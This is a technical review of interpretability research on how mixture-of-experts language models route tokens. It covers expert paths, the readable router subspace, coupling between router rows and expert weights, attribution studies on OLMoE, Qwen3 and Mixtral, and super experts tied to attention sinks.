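A token's path is the sequence of experts it passes through, layer by layer. According to the paper, a single expert receives tokens with several unrelated functions, but tokens that share a path tend to share a function, even across languages and spellings. The main example is the colon, which takes one path in a Python type annotation, another when it introduces a list and a third between hours and minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found similar groups, with some paths handling mostly punctuation and others mostly names or verbs of speech. These groups also appeared in models with ordinary routers, which lack the constraint that the paper proposes.

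Some of this coherence comes from dividing the text more finely. Three successive top-ranked choices among 64 experts define 262,144 possible paths, and small groups of tokens tend to look more uniform than large ones. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that clusters in the part of the residual stream that the router can read mix fewer meanings than clusters in the whole stream. This is stronger evidence because both clusterings can be made equally fine.

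Herbst and colleagues see single experts as less mixed than this. They describe them as fine-grained task specialists whose neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models do. The disagreement may come partly from their focus on what experts output, since a router could select an expert for many reasons even if the expert has one consistent effect.

To test whether paths affect the output, Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto them in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each of 32 layers, they found the expert that most often ranked first for clock-time colons and added a constant to its logit while the model continued a Python type annotation. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output. When they forced a random path instead, digits made up 2%.

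Paths for topics had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as probable as a random path did, but their probability stayed below 1% and the generated text hardly changed. Paths for six of the nine topics tested, including medicine and food, had no reliable effect. The religion effect was far weaker in OLMoE and absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

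The forcing also gave the chosen expert a weight of about 0.96, well above the 0.42 or so that a naturally top-ranked expert gets. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert still made religious words more than three times as probable as normal, but at one-eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Removing one naturally selected expert had no clear effect either. These experiments support the claim that some paths have consistent effects, but they don't explain why the router puts a token on a path.

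Saying that a colon went to an expert "because it is on the clock-time path" only restates the choices that make up the path. However, *Beyond the Previous Layer* (2026) reports that in OLMoE and JetMoE, the experts selected in earlier layers improve predictions of the next choice beyond what the previous layer provides. The router reads only the current stream, not a record of earlier choices, so those choices must be a proxy for information in the readable part of the stream that the paper's summaries of recent layers missed.

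### Rotation between layers and a shared space

The part of a token's residual stream that the router cannot read changes little between neighbouring layers. Its cosine similarity from one layer to the next settles between 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The part the router can read changes much more, and *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* describes it as a control signal that rotates from layer to layer.

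Much of this contrast would appear even if the residual stream didn't change, because each layer's visible part depends on that layer's router. If two OLMoE routers read unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of the same vector, the two visible parts would have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.03, and the two blind parts about 0.97. The low similarity between visible parts therefore shows that successive routers read different directions, but not that the model rewrites its routing information at every layer.

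Labzin and colleagues tested whether those different directions carry related information. They centred each router, applied the same decomposition and described every token by its coordinates along the visible directions, 63 per layer in OLMoE. Because each layer's axes are arbitrary, they fitted one rotation per layer to bring the coordinates of the same tokens as close together as possible across all layers. This method, generalised Procrustes analysis, can rotate or reflect a layer's coordinates but can't stretch some directions relative to others, which limits how much agreement the fitting itself can create.

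They then fitted one linear map for all depths to predict a token's coordinates at the next layer. The table gives its R², the share of variance predicted on held-out Wikipedia text, beside three comparisons.

| Model | Visible dimensions | Shared map, unaligned | No change, aligned | Shared map, aligned | Separate map per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 31 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
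| OLMoE | 63 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny | 15 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 61 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The shared map achieves 79–90% of the R² of separate maps. Random rotations and two other ways of matching the axes gave at most 0.22, and matching each token with the wrong token in other layers removed nearly all the benefit. For OLMoE, sharing the map reduces the number of parameters by a little under half when the rotations are included. The paper counts about 4,000 parameters in the shared map and 60,000 in the separate ones, but this leaves out the rotations, which have 1,953 free values per layer.

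Labzin and colleagues tested whether the visible coordinates hold routing information specifically by comparing them with an equal number of the stream's highest-variance directions. In OLMoE, the high-variance directions were easier to predict from one layer to the next, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.50 for the visible coordinates. But a linear decoder recovered 99.8% of the selected experts from the visible coordinates and only 67% from the high-variance directions. Much of what persists between layers therefore helps little in choosing experts.

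Accuracy drops considerably when the coordinates are predicted first. After the shared map, all 63 dimensions recovered about 70% of OLMoE's selected experts, 16 dimensions recovered 57% and two recovered 32%. A few strong signals may predict the top-ranked expert fairly well, as the test with 2% of the coordinates suggested, but the full set of eight depends on many weaker signals.

The researchers also replaced the real routing coordinates with predicted ones while the model ran. In layers 9 to 13 of Granite, this raised the loss by 0.007 with the aligned map, 0.112 without alignment, and 0.150 in a random subspace of the same size. The aligned predictions therefore preserve much of what these routers use. However, errors built up quickly when predictions replaced many routers in a row, and averaging or sharing the router weights themselves badly damaged the models.

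The two papers mostly describe the same fact. Successive routers read different directions, which looks like rotation in the stream's own coordinates, and a fitted rotation for each layer undoes much of the difference. Rotation doesn't explain all of the change. If it did, the aligned coordinates would stay the same from layer to layer, and OLMoE's value in the "no change" column would be close to 1 instead of 0.28. The shared map raises this to 0.49, so part of the remaining change follows a pattern that repeats across layers. About half of the variance at the next layer is still unexplained, presumably in part because of what attention and the experts add in between.

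### Why the visible subspace names no concept

The choice of axes remains arbitrary after the coordinates are aligned, so there is no special reason to expect any single axis to represent a concept. The subspace also excludes few concepts. In OLMoE, a random direction in the residual stream typically has about 18% of its length inside the 63 dimensions that affect the router's choice, so nearly any feature can shift the router's margins a little. Because of superposition, thousands of features may overlap in those dimensions.

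Wang and colleagues are pessimistic about what geometry can explain, and conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states in general. In five models, they found that tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits, while tokens with different hidden states may or may not. The visible–blind split explains this, since two states can differ greatly but have the same visible part. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but different experts while it generated its answer.

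The colon's routing paths are a partial counterexample, because they do match functions that people can name. But the researchers chose the three functions in advance and generated text for each, so the routing separated categories that already had names.

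## Evidence from weights: comparing router vectors with the vocabulary and with expert weights

Each router weight vector belongs to one expert and stays fixed after training, whereas the axes of the readable subspace are arbitrary. Anyone with the model's weights can compare this vector with others of the same width without running the model on any text. Comparing it with the vocabulary might give a description in words, and comparing it with the expert's own weights might show whether the router picks the expert for the inputs that the expert responds to.

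### From a router row to a list of tokens

The recipe has four steps:

1. Subtract the layer's average row, as Labzin and colleagues do: *w̃*ₑ = *w*ₑ − *w̄*.
2. Multiply each coordinate by the gain of the normalisation before the router: *u*ₑ = *γ* ⊙ *w̃*ₑ.
3. Take the dot product of *u*ₑ with every token's row in the embedding matrix. Alternatively, use the unembedding matrix, with each row multiplied by the gain of the model's final normalisation.
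4. Sort the tokens by score and list the highest and lowest.

Skipping the first step, centring, can fill the lists with irrelevant tokens. With the three raw rows of the worked example, a token with embedding (1, 1, 1) scores 2 for every expert, so it has no effect on the choice. Yet it tops all three lists, above the example's own token, which scores at most 1.0. After centring, it scores zero for every expert, while the example's token scores 0.37 for A, −0.43 for B and 0.07 for C.

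The gains also matter because they can be large. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports final normalisation weights from roughly −1.10 to 81.50 in Gemma-2, a dense model. Gemma-2 adds one to these weights before applying them, so it multiplies at least one coordinate by about 82. A list made without the gain leaves out this scaling.

*Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) applies a similar method to the output vectors of neurons in dense layers, listing the 16 highest-scoring and 16 lowest-scoring tokens. It also repeats the projection after removing the one, four or eight strongest directions of the unembedding matrix. Those directions shift the scores of many tokens at once, so they can put the same tokens on the lists of unrelated vectors. Repeating the projection without them would also make sense for router rows.

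### The embedding product is part of the logit

The token's own embedding *t* contributes *w*ₑ · (*γ* ⊙ *t*) / RMS(*h*) to an expert's logit. After centring, this is the embedding product from the recipe divided by RMS(*h*). For a given token, RMS(*h*) is the same for every expert, so the product ranks the experts in the same order as the embedding's actual contribution. It ranks tokens for a given expert only approximately, because RMS(*h*) differs between tokens and contexts.

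The closest published evidence on this product comes from Li and colleagues, who computed the embedding's contribution in OLMoE on real text. They collected each token's scores for all the experts into one vector and mapped these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Most of the vectors clustered by part of speech. Function words formed separate clumps, while content words were mixed together.

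That pattern is real, but it may be weak evidence about the router. Words with the same part of speech tend to have similar embeddings, and multiplying them by random router rows would preserve much of that similarity. Comparing the map with one made from random rows would show how much the trained rows add.

The embedding product also gives a token the same ranking of experts in every context. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gave a small experimental model the word "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. Of the experts chosen in either context at the first routing step, 14% were chosen in both. The embedding can't explain that difference. Its influence on routing also falls quickly with depth, so an embedding list can explain more about routing in the first few layers than in later ones.

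### The unembedding product compares two ways of reading the stream

Multiplying a router row by the unembedding matrix measures how similar the row's direction is to each token's unembedding direction. The model does not compute this product during routing. The router and the unembedding both take the residual stream as input, but at different depths and for different purposes. If "river" scores highly for an expert, moving the stream in the direction that most raises the final score of "river" would also raise the expert's centred logit.

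The similarity between two weight vectors' directions doesn't determine how similar their readings are on real text. For example, if one vector reads the first coordinate of a stream and another reads the second, their dot product is zero, but their readings always agree if the two coordinates are equal on every token. Whether they are equal depends on the streams the model actually produces, which can't be determined from the two vectors alone.

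Projecting an expert's output onto the vocabulary, which Herbst and colleagues call direct logit attribution, approximates a real contribution to the next-token scores, because the model adds that output to the residual stream and multiplies the final stream by the unembedding matrix. The resulting words describe what the expert promotes once it runs. The router weight vector is never added to the stream, so projecting it onto the vocabulary does not approximate a contribution of this kind.

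Like the logit lens, the unembedding product is also less reliable in layers far from the output. The tuned lens, which *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes as an extension of the logit lens, learns a separate correction for each layer to improve predictions from intermediate layers.

Multiplying router vectors by the unembedding matrix is more likely to give useful token lists in late layers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE's later layers specialise more by the token the model is about to predict than by the token it is reading. This is a reason to try unembedding lists in those layers, but the finding comes from counting where tokens were routed and doesn't show that the lists work.

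### Nobody seems to have tested the lists

No one appears to have published a test of either projection on the router rows of any language model, whether in a paper, a forum post or a hackathon report. The share of experts that would give a coherent list is therefore unknown, as is the share expected by chance.

Published token lists for experts come from other methods. *Self-Routing* (2026), for example, lists the 20 tokens most often routed to each expert across about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers onward, it finds stable groups such as punctuation, function words and numbers. But its model takes expert scores directly from certain coordinates of the hidden state, so there is no router matrix to project. Counting also favours common tokens, which can appear on many experts' lists even if no expert prefers them.

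A proper test would need a baseline, because even a random direction may produce a coherent list. Related tokens have similar embeddings, so several forms of one word may appear together at the top. Random mixtures of a layer's centred router rows would be a good baseline, since they lie in the same readable subspace but belong to no expert. Raters could then score real and random lists without knowing which were which. The real lists would still have to predict routing on new text to count as explanations.

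I would not expect the lists to be clean.

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert specialises in a set of unrelated fine-grained features, and a single router row that serves all of them would rank tokens from several groups highly. Another weight-based method, matching sparse features to router rows by cosine similarity, has also given weak results.

### Why training links a router row to its expert

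Comparing a router row with the expert's own weights avoids the vocabulary altogether. In most recent models, an expert computes

*E*(*x*) = *W*_down (SiLU(*W*_gate *x*) ⊙ *W*_up *x*)

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. Each neuron has one row in *W*_gate and one in *W*_up, and both rows take a dot product with *x*, just as the router row does.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show what follows for training. If a weight vector *v* affects the loss *L* only through *v* · *x*, the chain rule gives

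gradient of *L* with respect to *v* = (∂*L* / ∂(*v* · *x*)) *x*

The bracket is a single number, so each token moves the router row and the neuron rows along the same line, the direction of *x*. An expert that the router doesn't select has no effect on the output, so the token doesn't change that expert's weights. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights both accumulate weighted sums of the inputs routed to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

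Those sums can give the same input different coefficients, even ones with opposite signs. Suppose an expert receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training adds both to the router row, but adds the first to a neuron's row and subtracts the second, the results are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Training on the same inputs therefore makes the rows likely to resemble each other but does not guarantee it. Ahrac and colleagues also concede that AdamW, the optimiser they used, removes any guarantee, because it rescales each coordinate separately and so changes the direction of the updates.

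The argument about unselected experts also requires the softmax to cover only the chosen experts, as in Mixtral. In OLMoE, the logits of unselected experts appear in the softmax denominator, so their router rows receive some gradient too. *Redesign Mixture-of-Experts Routers with Manifold Power Iteration* (2026) points out that ordinary routers are not explicitly constrained to reflect their experts' features.

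### How well routers and experts match

Ahrac and colleagues measured the coupling through activations, which requires running the models on text. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same 1,000 Wikipedia titles. At the last token of each title, they compared each selected expert's router logit with the lengths of *W*_gate *x* and *W*_up *x*. In all three models, higher logits went with longer vectors, meaning that the expert's neurons received stronger input.

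Comparing selected experts with unselected ones on the same tokens gives less uniform results. The table shows the difference in average length, in standard deviations.

| Model | Gate difference | Layers above zero | Up difference | Layers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

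Only OLMoE has a clear difference for both matrices. Even there, the difference is less than half a standard deviation, so many unselected experts would have responded more strongly than the selected ones. The router row is related to what its expert responds to, but is a poor summary of it.

In OLMoE, the correlation between logit and response was already present after 5,000 training steps. It declined after 20,000 steps but stayed positive. In a model that Ahrac and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was higher for real router–expert pairs than for randomly matched ones, so it depends on the particular pair.

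They then tested whether experts use the direction that got them selected. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions derived from the same expert's weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison did. In layer 13, the loss fell slightly.

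This is decent evidence that the router and the expert usually depend on some of the same information. But part of the gap may come from how much of the input is removed. The router tends to select an expert when the input has a large component along that expert's router row, so removing that component may take away more of the input than removing the component along a typical comparison direction.

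### What load balancing does to the rows

The load-balancing penalty uses the routing probabilities of all the experts, so every token contributes a gradient to every router row. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this breaks the coupling. They trained two models with about a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, one with the penalty and one that balanced its experts by adjusting biases. In the three layers they measured, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, but 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases.

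The coupling could still be intact despite these numbers. If the rows have equal lengths, an average similarity of 0.63 means that the part they all share, which doesn't affect the choice of expert, makes up about 64% of each row's squared length. Centring the rows removes this shared part, and the remaining 36% could match the experts as well as before. Comparing the centred rows with the expert weights would show whether it does.

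The penalty may not be the main cause of the similarity. Softmax ignores a shift common to all the logits, so the penalty's gradients for any one token sum to zero across the rows. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty can't move the average row. But the model with the penalty also had a router z-loss, a second penalty that discourages large logits, which can push all the rows in the same direction. The z-loss or AdamW's rescaling seems a more likely source of the part the rows share.

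For token lists, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Ahrac and colleagues describe this combination of penalties as the one used to train OLMoE and Mixtral. If their router rows are equally similar, uncentred token lists for different experts would look much alike.

### Whether a row is an average of its inputs

If a router row mostly accumulates its expert's inputs, it might represent the typical token sent to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues explored this by replacing the learned rows with running averages of the inputs routed to each expert. Their router selects experts by the cosine similarity between the token's vector and these averages, plus a balancing bias. A model trained with this router reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 15.40 on its training text, compared with 15.01 for a model with a learned router and the same kind of bias.

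Router rows made from averages can evidently achieve most of what learned rows do, at least in the one model size tested. This doesn't show that learned rows are averages, because two routers can divide the tokens differently and still produce equally good models. Training also subtracts an input from a row when a higher logit would have increased the loss, so a learned row should reflect a contrast between tokens more than a typical token.

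The router based on averages did worst on rare tokens and close choices. In the tenth of tokens with the narrowest gap between the last selected expert and the next, its loss was 0.044 nats higher than the learned router's, compared with 0.016 nats in the tenth with the widest gap. So reading a row as a typical input is likely to mislead most when two experts are nearly tied, which is also when an explanation must be most precise.

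Even a perfect match would not establish the expert's function. The coupling involves *W*_gate and *W*_up, which determine what an expert responds to, but not *W*_down, which determines what it adds to the residual stream.

### Readable centroids in a cosine router

Ternovtsii and Bilak claim that a different kind of router makes the functions of experts directly readable. Their router projects the residual stream into 64 dimensions and selects the experts whose learned vectors in that space, called centroids, have the highest cosine similarity with the projection. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters, eight layers and 1,024 experts per layer, and were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each expert has only one input direction and one output direction.

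Ternovtsii and Bilak assign words to experts by projecting the output directions, not the centroids, onto the vocabulary. This gave clearly single-topic lists for about 15% of the experts. In 62% of the experts, the output direction is nearly at right angles to the input direction, so the words an expert promotes may have little to do with the inputs it responds to. A list of those words is a poor guide to why the router selected the expert.

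The contrast with linear routers is also smaller than it seems. Dividing by the length of the projected stream doesn't affect the ranking, just as dividing by RMS(*h*) doesn't in a linear router. If the projection is a single matrix *P* and each centroid *c*ₑ has length one, the router ranks experts by

*c*ₑ · (*P h*) = (*P*ᵀ *c*ₑ) · *h*

A linear router with rows *P*ᵀ*c*ₑ would pick the same experts. One could project those rows onto the vocabulary in the same way, and the resulting token lists would need the same tests.

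Ternovtsii and Bilak show that the centroids lead to experts with predictable effects. Moving a token's routing position towards the centroid of an expert for time words made time words more likely in 98% of 44 prompts. But steering worked about as well with a linear router, and the label "time words" again came from the expert's output direction. They make no claim about models with billions of parameters or about full-sized experts, which have many neurons and so no single output direction to read.

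## Evidence from attribution on real text: which earlier components contribute to the choice

A router's weights show what would raise an expert's logit, but not what raised it at a particular token. Finding that out requires running the model on text and splitting the resulting logits into contributions from earlier components. Li and colleagues did this for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral.

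The study used the first 32 tokens of random passages from C4, a large collection of web text. It used 1,000 passages to study token embeddings and 5,000 to study layers and attention heads. In passages this short, attention has little earlier text to draw on, so the results may understate its influence in long documents.

### How the study measures influence

In the last layer of OLMoE, 32 components (the embedding, 16 attention layers and 15 earlier expert layers) each contribute to the logits of 64 experts. That makes 2,048 numbers per token. Li and colleagues reduce each component's 64 contributions to three:

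- the variance of the contributions across the experts
- the average positive score, which is the sum of the positive contributions divided by the number of experts
- the average negative score, which is the same for the negative contributions

They then average each measure over tokens and passages. They leave out the first token of each passage, where the contributions follow a completely different pattern.

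Variance ignores shifts common to all the experts. It also doesn't require picking a rival expert at each token, which suits a survey of this size. But a component's variance isn't its share of the decision, because contributions can cancel. In the worked example with three experts, the components' variances were 0.109, 0.087 and 0.062, totalling 0.258. The variance of the full logits was only 0.136, because the attention head's contribution partly cancelled those of the other two components.

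The covariance between each component's contributions and the full logits would avoid this problem. It is 0.121 for the embedding, 0.103 for the earlier expert and −0.089 for the head. These values do add up to 0.136, and the head's negative value means that its contributions ran counter to the final ranking.

Variance also gives weight to experts with no chance of being selected. The threshold margin that Lasy and colleagues use avoids this, but must be computed separately for each token and expert.

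The overall patterns stayed much the same when Li and colleagues changed the number of experts that OLMoE runs from 8 to 4, 16 or 64, and when they used mathematical reasoning text instead of web text. Replacing the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, the tenth or the last also had little effect on the patterns in later layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap between the eighth and ninth experts matters little for later routing. That gap still determines which of the two runs, so an explanation of the choice itself has to account for it.

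### Embeddings fade and expert layers take over

The embedding strongly influences the first two expert layers. Its variance then falls rapidly with depth, by a factor of roughly 100 in OLMoE.

Normalisation can account for much of this decline. The embedding stays in the stream unchanged, but later components make the stream vector longer, so the normaliser divides everything in it by a larger number. If the vector becomes ten times as long, the embedding's variance falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, even if the routers respond to the embedding's direction as strongly as before.

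*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) supports this. It tested an earlier claim that routing is independent of context, and found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle layers. Saying that a token always goes to the same expert can therefore be a fair explanation near the input, but it becomes a poor one in later layers.

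Attention affects OLMoE's routing most in the first block, where the first attention layer influences the router. An attention layer has less influence on routers further away from it. From the fifth expert layer onwards, earlier expert layers usually have a higher variance than attention layers.

Length is probably part of the reason. After scaling by the normaliser, the longest attention-layer contributions in OLMoE are about 8 units long, and the longest expert-layer contributions are about 16. A vector twice as long produces four times the variance if the router is equally sensitive to both directions. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the longest contributions come from late layers, which don't always have the highest variance.

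Context may still matter a lot even though the expert layers contribute most. The split assigns each contribution only to the component that wrote it to the token's stream, but an expert's output depends on what attention brought in before it. Knowing that an earlier expert raised the logit narrows down where to look next, but doesn't show what that expert responded to.

### Much of the apparent inhibition doesn't affect the choice

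Li and colleagues also describe promotion as local and inhibition as more global. In OLMoE, positive scores from attention come mainly from the first two attention layers. Negative scores come from the first attention layer and from most layers acting on routers in or near their own block, and they get stronger with depth. Here, "global" can only mean that inhibition occurs at most depths, since the links between a layer and nearby routers are short.

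Expert layers show less contrast. The second and fifth have strong positive and negative scores, and scores of both signs also appear between neighbouring layers.

The sizes vary widely between models. The table gives the approximate extremes on the colour scales of the paper's maps, without the first token.

| Model | Attention layers, positive | Attention layers, negative | Expert layers, positive | Expert layers, negative |
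|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.3 | −4 | 0.06 | −1.25 |
| Mixtral | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In these figures, a component's average positive and negative scores add up to its average contribution over all the experts, which has no effect on their ranking. In Qwen3, at least one attention layer has an average negative score of about −4, while no attention layer has an average positive score much above 0.3. That layer therefore lowers the average expert's logit by more than 3. The variance of every attention layer in Qwen3 is below 1, so most of this "inhibition" applies equally to all 128 experts and does not affect which ones the router chooses.

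The same applies, to a lesser degree, to OLMoE's strongest negative scores from attention. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite the largest attention scores are positive, which suggests that the direction of the common shift is an arbitrary result of training. The different ranges of promotion and inhibition may therefore reflect this shift more than any competition between experts. Recomputing the maps from centred contributions would settle this without new data.

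### What attention heads contribute

Li and colleagues split the attention layers of OLMoE (256 heads) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (432 heads) into individual heads. They used variance to measure each head's influence on the router in the same block as the head. In OLMoE, the variances span about three orders of magnitude, and the highest are mostly in the first two attention layers.

Many heads give mostly negative scores, and a few, such as A7H15 and A9H6, give mostly positive ones. In Li and colleagues' notation, A7H15 is head 15 of attention layer 7, counting from zero. These scores have the same weakness as the layer scores. A0H1 is more interesting because its scores are positive for some experts and negative for others.

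A head's variance doesn't show what the head does. To connect the two, Li and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task for which researchers had already worked out the roles of heads in an older model, GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, then mentions John again and ends with "gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Li and colleagues generated 5,000 such prompts for OLMoE.

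They first used path patching to find the heads that matter for the answer. Path patching replaces one head's direct contribution to the output with its value on an altered prompt, and measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. It found four name-mover heads (A12H12, A13H8, A13H10 and A13H11), which attend to names and promote them as the next token. Three other heads in layer 13 also attend to names but lower the names' scores.

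Li and colleagues then measured how much each head affects the last router at the final word, "to", through each name the head attends to. The name movers clearly influenced the router through "Mary" but had very little influence through the first "John". The heads that suppress names had more influence through the second "John". Heads without a known role in the task mostly had less influence than either group.

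This is the closest the study comes to explaining the router's choice in words. It suggests that the router's input at "to" contains the name the model is about to produce, and that particular attention heads put it there. This fits the earlier finding that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the predicted token than on the current one.

The measured effects are tiny, however. The highest variance on the scale is about 0.0006, so a single head moves the experts' logits apart by only about 0.02 through one name. If four such heads shifted the logits in exactly the same pattern, their joint variance would be 16 times as large, and the logits would move apart by about 0.1. A shift of that size could decide a close choice, but explaining a particular choice would require comparing each expert's shift with the selection margin, and the variances don't show which experts gained from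 "Mary".

Li and colleagues also note that the map of these influences resembles the heads' attention weights. Much of that resemblance follows from the algebra, because a head's contribution from a source token is its attention weight times a vector. The more informative cases are the exceptions, some early and middle heads that attend to the names but have little effect on the last router. An attention map alone would overstate their role in routing.

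### A few experts influence routing many layers later

The most striking patterns in the layer maps are stripes, where one expert layer has an unusually strong influence on many later routers. OLMoE has two, at expert layers 1 and 4. Li and colleagues split these layers into individual experts and traced the first stripe to M1E9 (expert 9 of expert layer 1) and the second to M4E14.

Both experts' influence peaks around layer 6, peaks again near layer 10 and then declines. The influence of a third expert, M2E30, rises steadily to a peak in the last layer.

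Qwen3 has more of these experts, and its maps show many stripes, some of them in attention layers. M2E92 has the strongest influence on nearly all later routers, up to 45 layers away. M3E82 also has a lasting but smaller effect. M1E68 strongly affects the next layer and then fades quickly. The influence of five experts from the middle and later layers, including M21E69 and M33E69, rises to a peak before fading.

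DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral show few stripes, and some of these are only slightly stronger than their neighbours. In Mixtral, M1E3 has little influence on the next layer but relatively high influence on layers 28 to 31.

An expert with this much influence when it runs may run on only a few tokens. In OLMoE, single experts reach variances of up to about 6, roughly ten times the highest value for a whole expert layer. This is most likely because the single-expert figures cover only the tokens on which each expert ran, while the layer figures cover all tokens. If so, M1E9 runs on fewer than the one in eight tokens it would get under perfect balance, and it does not affect most routing choices.

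### Reasons and background offsets

A component can make a large contribution that is the same at every token. Suppose it always adds 3 to expert A's logit and subtracts 3 from expert B's. Its contribution has high variance across experts, and removing it would change many choices, so it is a cause of those choices. But it acts like a router bias and can't explain why one token went to A and another to B.

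A component's average contribution to each expert over many tokens is its background offset. Subtracting this average would leave the part that varies from token to token. Li and colleagues measure variance across experts at each token, so their figures include both parts.

The clearest case of routing that has little to do with meaning involves the first token of a text. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts with extreme outputs and found three "super experts" among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The largest output values of these three are 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next expert. Skipping the three raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while skipping three random experts barely changed it.

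Their account has four steps:

1. The routers in layers 1 to 3 give the first token an exceptionally high score for the super experts.
2. Those experts add enormous values to a few coordinates of its stream.
3. The enormous values make later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.
4. Because the first token's value vectors are short, a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the stream. The sink gives heads a way to do almost nothing.

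Su and colleagues found the same super experts in tests on web text, encyclopaedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code. The first token's position at the start of the text therefore explains the choice of a super expert better than any description of the content. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, adds that the pattern persists despite the balancing penalties used in training.

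The three super experts in Qwen3 (M1E68, M2E92 and M3E82) are also among the most influential experts that Li and colleagues found. But they excluded the first token, so the influence they measured must come from other tokens that reach these experts. Some of those tokens may also be sinks, since a text can have more than one.

In the other models, the overlap is weaker. Li and colleagues ranked experts by their influence on the next layer, and the two super experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite came 55th and 7th. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, and its single super expert came eighth. The ranking leaves out the token where the most extreme outputs occur, so these results don't prove that extreme outputs have little effect on routing.

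Even the lasting influence of M2E92 is arguably background. An expert's output stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, and even a random direction lies partly in the subspace that a router reads. A long enough vector will therefore affect nearly every later router, whether or not it carries useful information.

M2E30 in OLMoE is harder to explain this way. Its output at a token doesn't change once written, and the normaliser usually shrinks it as the stream grows. Its influence still rises up to the last layer, so later routers must respond more strongly to its direction. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the stripes to router weights that partly align across layers. This alignment would make sense if the output marks a kind of token that later routers treat differently, although training could also have produced it for other reasons.

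These results lack a description of the tokens that reach these experts. "M2E30 ran earlier" identifies a contributing component, but an explanation that a person could use must also include why M2E30 ran and what its output represents.

### Predicting a choice from earlier choices

Knowing which experts ran earlier lets us predict later routing fairly well, even without measuring any contribution. *Beyond the Previous Layer* used a linear model to predict a later layer's router logits from only the lists of experts selected for the same token in preceding layers. The table shows the share of variance the model explained on held-out Wikipedia text, by the number of preceding layers covered.

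| Model and predicted layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 11 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 12 | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.647 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| JetMoE, layer 12 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.383 | – |
| JetMoE, layer 20 | 0.139 | 0.249 | 0.344 | 0.355 | – |

In OLMoE, most of the predictive power comes from the previous layer, and older choices add 0.067. This analysis was exploratory and reused samples from an earlier experiment. The JetMoE test is stronger evidence because it was a preregistered comparison between one layer and four. The gains were 0.143 and 0.205, with confidence intervals well above zero.

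Older choices may help more in JetMoE because each list of selected experts contains less information, leaving more for the other lists to add. A JetMoE layer selects two of eight experts, which gives 28 possible lists, compared with billions in OLMoE.

A small neural network that saw only the latest list did hardly better than the linear model, but adding the three older lists raised its score by 0.171 and 0.219. A larger network that saw only the latest list didn't close the gap, so the gain from the older lists doesn't come from using too simple a predictor. Each sample contributed only one token, at position 127 of its context, so the results may not hold for other positions.

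*Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead concludes that routers in existing methods work relatively independently, because it found low mutual information between the routing of different layers. The two results don't directly conflict, since mutual information between routing distributions and variance explained by a fitted model are different measures. Still, "independently" is a poor description of OLMoE, where a model fitted to the previous layer's list alone reaches an R² of 0.6.

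None of this shows which earlier components contribute to the choice, because the router's input is the residual stream, not a list of earlier choices. Earlier choices can predict later ones simply because both depend on the same property of the token, such as being a number. *Beyond the Previous Layer* itself says that its results do not establish causal memory.

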